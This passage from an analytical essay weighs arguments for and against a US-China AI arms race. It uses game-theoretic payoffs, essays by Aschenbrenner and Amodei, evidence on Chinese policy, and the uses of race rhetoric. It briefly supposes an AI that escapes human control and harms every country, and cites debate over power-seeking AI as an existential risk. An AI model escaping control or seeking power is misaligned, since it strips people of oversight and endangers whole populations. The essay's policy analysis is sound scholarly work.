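At 90 percent, a city gains 25 by taking a horse, whatever the other city does, but if both take one, both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, a city loses 25 by taking a horse, whatever the other does. If its rival takes one, it can expect to lose 21, but taking one too would raise the loss to 46. Below 80 percent, neither city has a reason to race, even though the treasure and being ahead are worth as much as before.

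People may race anyway, as many participants did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

Grace's image fits AI less well in one respect, because soldiers in one city's horse needn't harm the other city, whereas an AI that escapes control could harm every country. Suppose the same craftsman built both horses, so both contain treasure or both contain soldiers. Suppose also that soldiers from either horse would sack both cities. At a 70 percent chance of treasure, a city can still expect to lose 25 by going first. But if its rival has already taken a horse, it can expect to lose 81 by holding back and 46 by following, since its own caution no longer protects it.

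So when the hazard is shared, the cities are in an assurance game. Grace's argument still gives each city a reason not to start and a strong reason to talk to the other, but no selfish reason to hold back once it is sure its rival will go ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a similar case for mutual restraint between states.

Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Some officials have already decided which risk is greater. According to Arbel and Tokson, Pete Hegseth declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI not doing what people want. His claim does answer Grace, since it is about the payoffs, but it needs evidence about both risks.

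### The case for winning

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a critical essay on LessWrong, sets out the argument for racing. A sufficiently powerful AI may give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, and that country's values would then shape the future. If Americans want the future to reflect their values, the United States has to build such an AI before its rivals, especially China.

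Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Transformer, he warned that China's leaders would come to see AGI's importance, and that the survival of free countries depended on the outcome. He proposed spending a trillion dollars on computing and energy to beat China. Soon afterward, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if others take his advice, but someone who sincerely believed the argument might well have made the same investments.

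Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gave the lead a more specific purpose, which was to give democracies something to bargain with. It proposed that a group of allied democracies develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. The allies would then offer authoritarian countries a share in the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face the allies' military power, strengthened by AI. Two years later, Amodei was asking the labs to slow down, but he still wanted to begin with the democracies.

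These writers mainly worry that if America delays, someone worse may develop powerful AI first. Vice President Vance has warned that if America pauses to work on safety, everyone could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The history of industrialization makes the fear of falling behind reasonable, though it doesn't show that a few months would matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the same premise, that AI could greatly amplify a state's power.

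Delay also deprives people of the benefits of AI, such as better healthcare and faster growth. If AI would raise economic growth by one percentage point a year, a country that waited five years would be about 5 percent poorer at every later date than if it had started at once. This loss doesn't depend on what China does, so people would have to weigh it against the danger even without any rivalry.

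The argument about getting there first depends on whether China will race. If the countries are in an assurance game, an American government should race only if it is fairly sure that China will. Transformer found little sign of an official Chinese race to AGI. The government's main AI plan, AI+, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power in one place, as a state-led project would probably require. The Wire China reaches the same conclusion, as do Rendall and colleagues.

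This evidence weakens the case for racing but doesn't settle the question. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a company can do so without a government plan. China's restraint may also come more from a shortage of chips than from choice, in which case it could end when the shortage does. And a secret project would not appear in a published plan.

### What talk of a race does

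If a government wrongly believes that its rival is racing, it may start the race itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that race rhetoric, like a real race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as industry groups competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead the world in AI. But they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

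Arbel and Tokson explain how the belief in an AI race could fulfill itself. One government invests heavily because it thinks it is in a race. The other takes the investment as a sign of aggression and responds, and the first treats the response as proof that it was right. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that American companies aim their warnings at Washington, but Chinese leaders can hear them too. If they came to believe that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, they would have reason to speed up. If they thought they couldn't catch up, they might try to stop everyone else by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, even by moving against Taiwan.

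Fear of a rival's program has contributed to a real weapons program before. Scharre notes that German interest in chemical weapons during the First World War came partly from concern about French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither side gained much. But Germany feared a specific French program, which is different from having a general impression that countries are racing.

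Race language can also be useful to companies that want less regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Transformer, which collected these examples, also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

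*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can gain dominance in AI, and therefore security, by giving up safety oversight. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms race framing as a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government support. The framing could still be true even if companies profit from it. Companies also use it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants stricter controls on chip exports to keep China from overtaking America, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Those who question the race also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research organizations that helped shape policy under Biden.

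It is much harder to show that the language changed any decision, and the timing of one prominent example suggests that it didn't. David Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had held back American companies without regard to China. But Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model can't have been his reason. The two administrations' opposite policies on chips also suggest that politicians sometimes choose a policy first and then use the race to defend it.

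Samm Sacks of the research organization New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared this effect, but one person's remark doesn't show that China would otherwise have adopted stricter rules.

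Surveys show that many Americans share the politicians' view. Pew found that 43 percent consider it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's description of a race. We can't tell from either finding whether politicians' talk of a race shaped public opinion or repeated what voters already believed.

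An experiment could separate the two, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one that comes close. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to consider different arguments about an arms race with China, including a nationalist one, and concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. However, every participant first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment could therefore compare arguments about the race, but without a group that hadn't been told of one, it couldn't measure the effect of the race language itself.

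Race language can also be used to argue for slowing down. Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cited competitive pressure when they asked for ways to slow down together. People might find it easier to cooperate if they stopped describing the competition as a race, but they might also lose sight of why it is so hard for one company or country to slow down alone.
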